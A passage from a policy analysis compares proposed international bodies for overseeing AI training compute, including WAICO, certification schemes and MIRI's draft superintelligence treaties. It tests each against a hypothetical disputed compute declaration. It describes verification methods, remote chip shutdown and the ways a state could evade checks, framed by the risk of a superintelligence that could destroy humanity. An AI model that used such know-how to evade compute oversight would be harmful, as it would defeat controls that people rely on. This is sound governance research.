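Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

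- matching supply and demand for AI among its members
- strengthening cooperation on building AI capacity
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- cooperating in science and technology, including on open-source software
- promoting global AI governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

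This list includes no inspections, no duty to declare training compute and no procedure for establishing facts about a member. Even if members added such powers later, the limit to civilian uses would still be a problem. A state could try to keep inspectors out of a data centre by saying that its armed forces were using it, and WAICO would have no mandate to check whether that was true.

The voting rules are stronger than the functions. Under Article 7 the council can meet when two-thirds of the members are present, and it tries to decide by consensus. If every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, so a single state has no veto. The smallest majority that could carry a decision depends on how many states have joined:

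| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is more than 13, and two-thirds of a quorum of two is more than one. Abstentions could lower the number of votes needed if the council follows the usual practice of not counting them as votes. His larger worry, that WAICO could start work with three members and a quorum of two would make it close to a bilateral arrangement, holds either way.

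The council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it might well create one on training compute. Magliveras also raises the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, although the functions in Article 3 are mostly about coordination and consensus. Even with a binding guideline on compute, WAICO would still need staff who could take measurements and a right to enter the site before it could apply the guideline to a member that denied a breach. A member that objected to such changes could leave on a year's notice.

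WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts its members into ten classes with an extra one for the least developed countries. The council may also consider how developed a member is and what it can afford. Article 9 allows contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that the council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects. These rules are unremarkable for a body that runs training courses, but if WAICO judged the training of AI models, a gift from an AI developer would be a conflict of interest. The main protection would be a vote by the council, which would itself want the money.

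Magliveras describes no procedure for settling disputes. Founding treaties often have a clause for disagreements about what the text means, but such a clause would do little to help the rival state in the example. That state complains that another state gave a false compute figure, and Article 3 doesn't require anyone to give a compute figure.

In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Central European institute for Asian studies, two contributors disagree about how much WAICO will influence governance, but neither expects it to check anyone's training runs. Veronika Blablová doubts that WAICO is best seen as a norm-setting body. On present evidence, she thinks it mostly groups together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through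 Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 gives more weight to the institution itself, because organisations that train officials and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as good practice.

### Safety institutes and the US–China channel

Of these bodies, the AI safety institutes, government teams that test advanced systems, come closest to technical work on models. Ten members founded an international network of them in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work has included joint exercises where several institutes test the same model and compare their methods.

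The network can help its member institutes agree on how to measure a capability, but it has no treaty basis and no authority over developers. An institute or its government may be able to compel a company to cooperate, but only under domestic law and within its own borders. Some writers would give the institutes a joint power to pause development, which would require a quite different kind of agreement.

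China was not a founder of the network, and the United States is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. A dispute between these two leading AI powers would therefore have to go through the UN or directly between their governments. Kenya is the only one of the network's ten founders on SESEC's list.

The direct route between the two governments is new. In July 2026 TNW reported that they were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump, and in September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. An incident channel can be valuable without verification. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Silence could have led the other side to assume an attack, so each government had a strong interest in reporting such an incident and being believed.

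A compute declaration is different because the state that makes it may gain from a false one. A government chooses what to send through a channel, and agreeing to talk about incidents does not commit it to accepting an outside expert's account of its training runs. That would require a separate agreement that names a third party and provides some form of access.

### Is it better to stop at data?

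Supporters of an advisory body can point out that states join such bodies readily. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, and WAICO went from 29 founding members to 38 in less than four months. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights creates legal obligations, and Magliveras writes that almost two years after its conclusion, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

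This evidence is weaker than it looks. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Much of the most advanced training takes place in the United States, so a data-gathering body without it would miss a large part of what it was meant to observe. WAICO's growth is also weak evidence, because WAICO offers its members benefits. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a Tsinghua University centre, mentions 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries. States that join for training and technology might be much less keen on an organisation that asked for their chip inventories every 90 days.

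A better argument for a body that only collects data and advises is that governments need a shared account of a problem before they can agree on how to handle it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued its first assessment in 1990, which gave governments such an account before they concluded the UN climate convention in 1992. The panel also writes the guidelines countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions, but leaves it to separate expert teams to review the national inventories and judge whether each country has counted honestly.

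An AI panel could do something similar for training compute. Much of the dispute in the example was about what counts as training compute, and engineers could recommend definitions before any government had a case that depended on them. The UN panel's mandate to summarise research would probably have to expand slightly, though far less than it would for inspections. Governments would still have to adopt the definitions.

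The argument against stopping at a counting rule is that the rule does not show whether a state has followed it. Without a body that can examine the evidence, governments rely on their own intelligence services, which favors the few with good ones. An honest state also suffers, because no respected outsider can confirm its figure and settle the matter.

How much the lack of a formal ruling matters depends on how clear the data are. The test-ban organisation's sensors recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and governments did not need a ruling to work out what had happened. Power readings visible to every member might likewise reveal a large undeclared training run. In a dispute as narrow as the one in the example, each government would interpret the readings in its own favour. A body limited to data can therefore expose a gross violation if it has the data, but it would leave close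 cases unresolved. The bodies that exist today could not be sure of catching even gross violations.

### What would happen to the disputed declaration

Suppose the rival state still takes its complaint to these bodies. The UN panel has no procedure for receiving it. The panel might later write in an annual report that training runs commonly reach 35% to 50% utilisation, and both sides could quote that range. At the Global Dialogue, the two governments could each make a statement, and the meeting would then move on to other business.

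The safety institutes could examine the finished model if the accused state gave them access to it, but its performance would be too rough a measure of compute to settle such a small difference. If the two states had an incident channel, the rival could use it to ask for an explanation, but would presumably receive the original declaration again.

If both states were members, WAICO could produce the most official-looking result. The accused state would block consensus, and the council could then vote. With 38 members and the minimum attendance, 18 states could adopt a text that expressed concern or asked for more information. The secretariat, which carries out the council's decisions, would have no inspectors to send. The vote might look like a compliance decision, but the council would have made it without a technical finding. The accused state could fairly object that 18 governments had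 taken sides without checking the number in question.

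## Which proposals would judge a country's regulation instead of its training runs?

Under jurisdictional certification, an international agency would check whether a state's AI regulator meets an agreed standard, and the regulator would check the developers. The agency could do this without the right to enter data centres. Other states would restrict trade with any state that failed. The agency's technical findings would be about laws and officials. For example, it might find that a regulator has no engineers who can interpret a training log. In granting or refusing the certificate, the agency would decide whether the state had complied with its duty to regulate.

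*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave firms and AI projects to national regulators. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) tie a similar idea to the supply of chips.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

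Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing bodies, which all examine governments and leave the penalty to other governments.

| Body | What it examines | What other states can do |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic | Bar the state's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a state applies the international shipping rules | Turn away or detain its ships |
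| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether a state has laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and whether they work | Treat its transactions with more suspicion once the FATF has listed it |

The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own assessments of whether other countries can supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, and can keep all of a country's airlines out if its supervision is inadequate. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. The system also provides help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to give training.

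Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously, so the figures can't show how much the audits helped. For the FATF, they report that the share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that states change their laws to pass an assessment. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

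### What the International AI Organization would certify

A state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that its regulator could reliably enforce them. The organization would probably also assess results, as the FATF does with a list of 11 outcomes. As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each state require three licences:

- **Models.** A developer planning a run above a threshold such as 1e24 FLOP would tell the regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware.
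- **Firms.** A company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 AI chips would account for every chip it bought, refuse service to unlicensed developers, and report customers who train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems).

The regulator would need a technical way to check that a project ran on the declared hardware. Certification therefore passes the measurement problems of compute verification to national officials.

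Certified states could penalise an uncertified state by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and by ending exports of AI chips and other AI inputs to it. The import ban looks harder to enforce than its aviation equivalent, because airport officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, whereas a new drug carries no trace of the model that helped to design it. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to emerging techniques for marking the origin of digital files. They think the safety and security exceptions in world trade law would permit such restrictions if states did not apply them arbitrarily.

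*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes basic from strong enforcement. In the basic form, each state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong form, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they usually need it to impose a punishment. The strong form is also more brittle, because if one large market left, others could follow.

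Neither form requires a treaty, since national trade laws would provide the pressure to comply. The organisation could be a private non-profit, like the one that manages the internet's domain names. A commentary from the United Nations University favours a looser arrangement, in which states recognise each other's core safety standards and make transparency a condition of market access.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

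Belfield starts with national regulation of training runs above 1e26 FLOP, a threshold that would rise over time. Each national regime would begin with reporting duties and gradually add powers to refuse.

| Subject | First duty on companies | Possible later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Notify the government before a run | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval |
| Security | Describe the protection against theft and intrusion | Meet fixed security levels, the highest designed to stop other states |
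| Data centres | Report large sites and large foreign cloud jobs | Supply continuous anonymised usage reports and admit auditors |
| Release | Share the results of the company's own safety tests | Undergo independent tests, after which the regulator may refuse release |

The International AI Agency would harmonise these regimes, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. Belfield writes that Trager's organization would monitor jurisdictions while this agency would monitor projects, meaning firms and facilities, but describes the difference as a spectrum. The agency would start close to Trager's end. It would first compare what companies publish with their promises, national rules and the findings of the safety institutes. It would then add remote monitoring by cryptographic means, and finally visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might only examine randomly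 chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model inspection agreement.

The paper is less clear about who would certify a state. Its abstract refers to an "IAIA-certified" regime, which suggests that the agency decides. The main text says that chips would go to states "determined to be compliant" but doesn't say who would determine this. It adds that the agency could help monitor compliance, and that the participating states could reassess a state that corrects its failings. If the exporting states decide, the agency only supplies findings, and an exporter could ignore an unfavorable one to keep a customer.

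### Denying chips to uncertified states

Belfield's companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, copies Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that fail the agency's standards. They would build up to this in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its owners. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
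2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that responsibility for a missing chip falls on its last recorded holder. Random audits test the records.
3. Manufacturers add security features. One possibility is a chip that slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield argues that a few states could make this work, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling chips would not help a state for long, since new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that other states might resent it as they resent the nuclear treaty's division into haves and have-nots. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is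 more likely.

### What would happen to the disputed declaration

The site in the example, with its 1,024 H100-equivalents, would be far too small to fall under Belfield's regime. Even at full speed, it would need more than three years to reach 1e26 FLOP. Under Trager's illustrative figures, it would be just large enough to need a data-centre licence, but a run of 9.2e23 FLOP would not need a model licence. To compare the designs, suppose instead that every certified state must enforce the treaty's cap of 1e24.

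The rival state complains that the true figure was 1.05e24. The agency would ask whether the accused state's law uses the treaty's definition of training compute, whether the regulator can enter the site and demand logs, whether its engineers tested the claim of 35% utilisation, and whether anyone with an interest in the run could overrule them. If the answers are satisfactory, the state keeps its certificate and the declared number stands, although nobody outside the country has checked it. The rival could still be right, because a competent regulator can get a case wrong.

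Conversely, the state could lose its certificate even though its declaration was exact, if the regulator never looked at the logs. The agency might not examine this case. If the regulator handles 50 declarations a year and the agency reads five of the files at random, it has a 10% chance of reading the disputed one. That may be enough to judge how the regulator usually works, but it gives the rival little help.

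The penalty is also out of proportion to the offence. If one site might have exceeded the cap by 5%, revoking the country's certification would hurt every AI company there, so the agency would probably hesitate to do it. A warning like the FATF's "grey list" of countries with weak controls would help.

Trager's organization could rule on the number only when it monitors firms on a government's behalf. It would offer this service to governments that lack the capacity, and an accused government could invite it in to clear its name, though one with something to hide would not. Other states could make such monitoring a condition of trade, but Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and could make the certificate less valuable.

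Belfield's remote checks would not settle the dispute either. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips and learns only whether the chips are busy. The two states already agree that the chips were busy, and their dispute is about how much computing the chips did.

### What states could keep secret

The accused state would show its training code, data and logs only to its own regulator, which Trager and colleagues describe as a "firewall" between developers and international staff. This is a large concession to states with secrets, since re-execution requires those materials. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

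The standards themselves could still reveal sensitive information. Suppose a developer finds a method that achieves the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 1e24 FLOP should then fall to 1e23, but explaining why would tell competitors that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend the new figure without giving its reasons, as states sometimes give the IAEA intelligence without revealing the source. They accept that an unexplained recommendation would be less persuasive.

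Because of this secrecy, the agency would know least about the most advanced developers. Small states might let it monitor their firms directly, but Trager and colleagues expect the states with leading companies to regulate those companies themselves.

### When the regulator and the developer want the same thing

In the example, the state itself trained the model, so its regulator would be investigating its own government. O'Keefe warns that asking states to regulate their own AI development may be harder than asking them to regulate companies. The organization Trager proposes would not cover AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. WAICO has the same gap because it is limited to civilian AI.

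*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that laws on civilian AI often exempt defence and national security. Separate rules may apply there, but states often do not publish them, so a certifier with access only to public documents could not tell an unpublished rule from a missing one.

O'Keefe notes that governments may also go easy on private developers that are national champions, for security reasons. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described a possible agreement between the AI industry and the US administration on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokers. Even if such a regulator had excellent engineers, a certifier would still have to establish whether they could rule against the companies that funded it.

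A country's laws are easier to grade than its regulator's independence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers, from S down to D, by their rules for AI agents. Tier B requires policies specifically for agents, and tiers A and S also require regulatory action. These criteria distinguish governments that act from those that only publish rules, but they do not test whether a regulator would accept a false compute figure from a favoured developer.

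### When the state at fault makes the chips

Denying chips works best against states that buy them. If the United States lost its certificate, its allies could in theory withhold Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese manufacturing. Belfield considers this kind of leverage when discussing a joint US-led AI project, and notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

China is a different case because export controls already deny it access to chips, so the agreement would influence it mainly by offering chips in return for regulation. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes China as short of chips and reserving its limited production for domestic use. The offer should therefore be attractive now, but less so as Chinese production grows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that China would honor such an agreement, arguing that it has taken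 the benefits of trade agreements and used its national power to block enforcement. If it did the same with AI, other states might find it hard to withdraw a certificate once they had granted it one.

Any state would also keep the chips it already had. At the declared speed, the site in the example could complete about eleven more runs of 1e24 FLOP in the year after the penalty. Only a feature that let exporters switch the chips off remotely would stop these runs.

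Since 2025, the United States has moved away from sorting countries in advance. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set three tiers of access to chips, with eighteen allies in the top tier, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration announced its withdrawal that May and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted, not the quality of a country's AI regulation. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company could therefore bring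 chips to Malaysia without a licence, however weak Malaysia's AI regulator was.

Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. These penalties resemble the ones Trager and colleagues propose, except that one government decides when to apply them, based on its own security.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A certificate from such a body would matter only if the chip-making states agreed to act on it, and their existing cooperation has other aims. Seven states signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on secure technology supply chains (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources,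 *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The signatories included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. Eleven months later, Singapore was one of the five countries on the new American licence list.

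## Which proposals would let the agency rule on individual training runs?

Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects any superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, would require developers to get clearance for every training run above a fairly low threshold. International officials would enter the data centre before training starts and could order a run to stop. By contrast, an agency that certifies regulators might never review an individual run.

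The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 as a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) modeled on the OPCW, with a conference of all members, a 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Scher and colleagues published the second in November 2025. It keeps most of the articles but replaces the agency with a coalition, whose Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) coordinates inspections that the states largely carry out themselves. Both texts define artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

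The cap of 1e24 FLOP predates the MIRI drafts. A 2023 draft treaty proposed a global moratorium on AI systems above that level and national regulation of systems above 1e21 FLOP. It gave nobody the power to rule on individual training runs. States would have reported their own large concentrations of hardware, reviewed the thresholds at a yearly conference in Geneva, and settled disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also have promised to negotiate in good faith over an agency that could verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. The MIRI drafts describe such an agency in detail.

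### Where the thresholds sit

Both MIRI drafts sort training runs by size. Below 1e22 FLOP, developers need no approval and nobody monitors them. From 1e22 to 1e24, their government must report the run in advance, and the technical staff may monitor it. States must forbid runs above 1e24. The separate limit of 1e23 FLOP on later training would stop developers from substantially improving existing large models, many of which anyone can download.

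Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper one. Partly for that reason, clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the monitored facilities. The example site, with 1,024 H100-equivalents, would pass the lower threshold within eight hours at its declared speed.

The ban would start at a level of training compute below the 2025 frontier, and further below today's. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5e24, and that a 1e24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 1e22 FLOP run costs about $10,000, so the duty to report would apply to small companies and university labs.

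MIRI uses compute as a proxy for a model's abilities because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes. "Scaling laws" describe how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, but they don't show what level of error corresponds to abilities such as doing AI research, and they apply only if algorithms and data stay the same.

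MIRI describes its compute thresholds as gambles. It is betting that 1e24 FLOP cannot produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, and that 1e22 FLOP cannot do so even with improvements people later make in secret. MIRI assumed the agreement would take effect one or two years after November 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run at the 1e24 cap would by then match what 3e24 to 9e24 FLOP could do in November 2025.

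In the disputed case, the difference between 9.2e23 and 1.05e24 FLOP determines whether the state broke the rule, but it would hardly change what the model can do. The technical staff would be enforcing a precautionary limit, so they could not defend a strict ruling by claiming the model became dangerous at 1e24 FLOP.

### What the technical staff could decide

The two drafts give their technical staff similar tasks. The main change in the November draft is that the two leading AI powers take over approval and see all the evidence.

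| Decision | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a run of 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | The ISIA can refuse, but 30 days of silence counts as consent | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
| Checking the training methods | The ISIA receives the code | Inspectors confirm that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist |
| Pausing a run | The ISIA, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour | The CTB, on the same ground |
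| Requiring chips to be off | The ISIA, if it cannot verify their use | The CTB, on the same ground |
| Changing thresholds in an emergency | The Director-General, for 30 days | The Director-General, for 30 days |
| Granting exemptions, for example for medical AI | The Executive Council, if the Director-General considers the activity safe | The CTB, subject to the council's veto |
| Receiving the evidence | The ISIA, which keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The CTB, which passes everything to the United States and China |

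### Approval before a run starts

Under the September draft, a report on a planned run must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give ISIA staff supervised access to the training data, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. The ISIA may ask for further documents. It approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training, and the developer reports each one it makes. The ISIA can ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model afterwards.

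Under the September draft, the ISIA can refuse a run if the state does not give it enough access to the data, although the commentary on the draft describes the arrangement as reporting without a need for approval. Silence for 30 days counts as consent, but this gives developers little protection from delay because the ISIA can pause this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. The state can then appeal against excessive delay to the Director-General or the council.

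Under the November agreement, silence no longer counts as consent. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the training facility and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. A Brazilian start-up that wanted to train a translation model with 2e22 FLOP would need signatures from two foreign governments. Article IV sets no deadline for their decisions and provides no appeal.

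The inspectors' main technical job is to compare the training code with a whitelist of permitted techniques that the CTB maintains. Whether code uses a listed technique is mostly a question of fact, on which competent engineers should usually agree. But Article IV does not limit refusals to that ground. An inspector could find nothing wrong with the code and still withhold approval because their home government did not want a competitor to have the model. The developer might have no way to tell that the refusal was political.

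### Pausing a run and switching off the chips

Both drafts would allow binding orders to pause a training run or a whole class of runs, and both place this power close to the engineers. The September draft gives it to "the ISIA" without specifying which of the agency's three organs would use it. It most likely means the Secretariat, since the commentary says the structure gives the Secretariat significant power so that it can decide quickly. Scher and colleagues give the power to the CTB, though either council member can veto its decisions.

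The agency could pause a training run if monitoring indicates worrisome capabilities or behaviour. Its technical staff would therefore have to judge the model itself, using whatever tests they can run on an unfinished checkpoint. They would also decide when it is safe to resume. The drafts do not define "worrisome", so a developer could not know in advance which test result would stop its run.

Different rules apply if the run is suspected of having passed the cap of 1e24 FLOP. A state that discovers such a run on its territory must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical staff's approval. If the state denies that the run has passed the cap, Article VII gives the technical staff a stronger power. Under that article, states accept continuous checks on how their large clusters use their chips. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power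 and network measurements, declarations of each job, and re-execution. If the technical staff conclude that these methods cannot give "sufficient assurance", the chips must be turned off, and inspectors or approved devices must continuously confirm that they stay off.

The drafts place much of the risk of an uncertain measurement on the operator. Inspectors only have to conclude that they cannot rule out that the operator trained an illegal model; they do not have to prove that it did. An honest operator with poor records could therefore lose the use of its chips. The drafts leave the technical staff to decide how much assurance is sufficient.

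The technical staff could also choose a milder measure and limit bandwidth, processing speed or number formats. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange data much faster than inference (running a finished model) does, so slow cables between them would make large-scale training impractical while letting a site keep answering users' questions. The November text adds the possibility of chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, which would give that power to the two governments.

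### Thirty-day emergency changes

The Director-General normally proposes changes to the thresholds, and the council accepts or rejects them. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the clusters that states must declare, or the limits on research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient training method and the Director-General cuts the cap to 5e23 FLOP. A site that is 20 days into an approved 30-day run of 9.2e23 FLOP has already used 6.1e23, which is above the new limit. Neither Article III nor Article IV exempts runs that are already under way. A developer would want an exemption, but one of those runs might be the reason the Director-General lowered the cap.

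According to the September commentary, world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, while the experts may not trust politicians with difficult technical questions. The commentary suggests that a real treaty could use different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each one matters and how soon the technology might make it outdated.

### Who would see the evidence

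The ISIA would keep what it learned about a declared run confidential unless it determined that the run violated the treaty. In that case, it would give all members enough information to determine whether a violation had occurred. Article XI separately lets the Executive Council make that determination. The agency, its members and its council could each judge the same run, and the draft gives none of them priority except by letting the council act on its own.

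Under the November agreement, the CTB must pass every declaration, measurement and inspection result unfiltered to the United States and China, while other members receive much less information. The two countries each run their own verification with help from their intelligence services, so neither has to trust the CTB's conclusions.

Article X conflicts with Article XIII of the same text. Article XIII lets the CTB test models that developers trained within the limits, to learn whether the thresholds are still low enough. The CTB may give the members a summary of the results but must protect sensitive details. Article X would require the CTB to send the details of a test to both governments, because they are information that the CTB generates. A developer in a third country would want to know which article prevails before handing over a model.

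### The disputed declaration under the September draft

These rules would change the dispute before it began. The state would have reported its run in advance, and the ISIA would have the training code, the estimate of 9.2e23 FLOP, access to the data and a month of measurements from the site. Suppose the rival state still believes that the true figure was 1.05e24. Articles X and XI set out what happens next:

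1. The rival notifies the accused state and informs the Director-General and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the rival, it can ask the council to help adjudicate. The council can have the Technical Secretariat collect more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
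3. The rival can also request a challenge inspection. If the council approves one, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.
4. The inspectors report what they find to the council.
5. If the council determines that the state violated the treaty, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which range up to sabotage and military strikes.

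The council has to seek consensus for 24 hours before it votes, so inspectors could be on site about a week after the complaint, which is fast for diplomacy. But at the declared speed, the site could do another 2.1e23 operations in that week, nearly three times the 7.6e22 that separates the declared run from the cap. If the run were still going, the rival would want the chips off while the council deliberated, and only the Secretariat's assessment under Article VII could get them shut off quickly.

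The Secretariat could answer much of the factual question from the checkpoints, the training data and re-execution at its own facility. The council would decide whether an abandoned first attempt counts.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that when a check fails, the mismatch between two results does not reveal its cause. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. The checks deter less if cheats can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement soon collapses from false alarms if inspectors treat every bug as a deliberate violation. The article proposes testing the system beforehand so that both sides know which false alarms are typical. Experts could then estimate how often an honest site would produce such a mismatch, but governments would still have to decide how small that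 chance must be before they punish anyone.

Suppose the Secretariat reports a range of 8.8e23 to 1.04e24 FLOP. The council might conclude that this does not prove a violation. But the Secretariat could still conclude that methods with such a wide margin cannot provide sufficient assurance, in which case the chips would have to be off. The accused state would then lose the use of its data centre because of a technical decision, even though the political decision went in its favour.

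A finding just above the cap would have disproportionate consequences. Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation is presumed to aim at creating superintelligence. If the council accepted 1.05e24, a 5% excess would be presumed to have that aim, which Protective Actions exist to prevent. Under the November version of Article XII, such actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, which should rule out an air strike over a disputed 5%. But a state needs only "credible evidence" to act, and the council reviews each action without having to approve it first. The short deadlines in Article XI are meant to give states a ruling before they lose patience.

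### The same dispute under the November agreement

The deadlines in the November agreement are the same, and so are the measures. What changes is who takes each step.

| Step | September draft | November agreement | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and reply | The two states | The two states | Claims by governments |
| Documents and technical sessions | Technical Secretariat | CTB | Technical finding, with recommendations |
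| Approval of an inspection | Executive Council | United States and China together | Political decision |
| Inspection of the site | Inspectors | Inspectors | Technical finding |
| Whether there was a violation | Executive Council | United States and China together | Compliance decision |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of hardware | Executive Council | United States and China together | Binding order |
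| Sanctions or Protective Actions | The council calls for them and states decide | The council calls for them and states decide | Recommendation, then political decision |

Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors. A state does not have to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. The inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

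How well this works depends on which countries are in dispute. If China accuses South Korea, a Chinese inspector will have read the training code and signed the approval, and China will have received all the CTB's measurements since, so it ought to be able to say where the extra 1.3e23 operations went. If Japan is the accuser, it has no automatic right to any of this and would depend on what the council considered appropriate to share.

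If the United States accuses China, or the reverse, the procedure can hardly produce a ruling, because the accused state must agree to both the inspection and any finding of a violation. The agreement relies instead on each of the two having enough evidence to judge for itself. That might deter cheating, since neither could count on hiding a large violation, but it would not give an honest government an independent ruling to show its accuser.

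### The limits on research

A cap on compute would lose its effect if developers learned to reach the same capabilities with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 1e24 FLOP today would take 1e22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. MIRI later published an analysis suggesting that catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, might be as fast as 60-fold a year. The same hundredfold drop would then take less than fourteen months.

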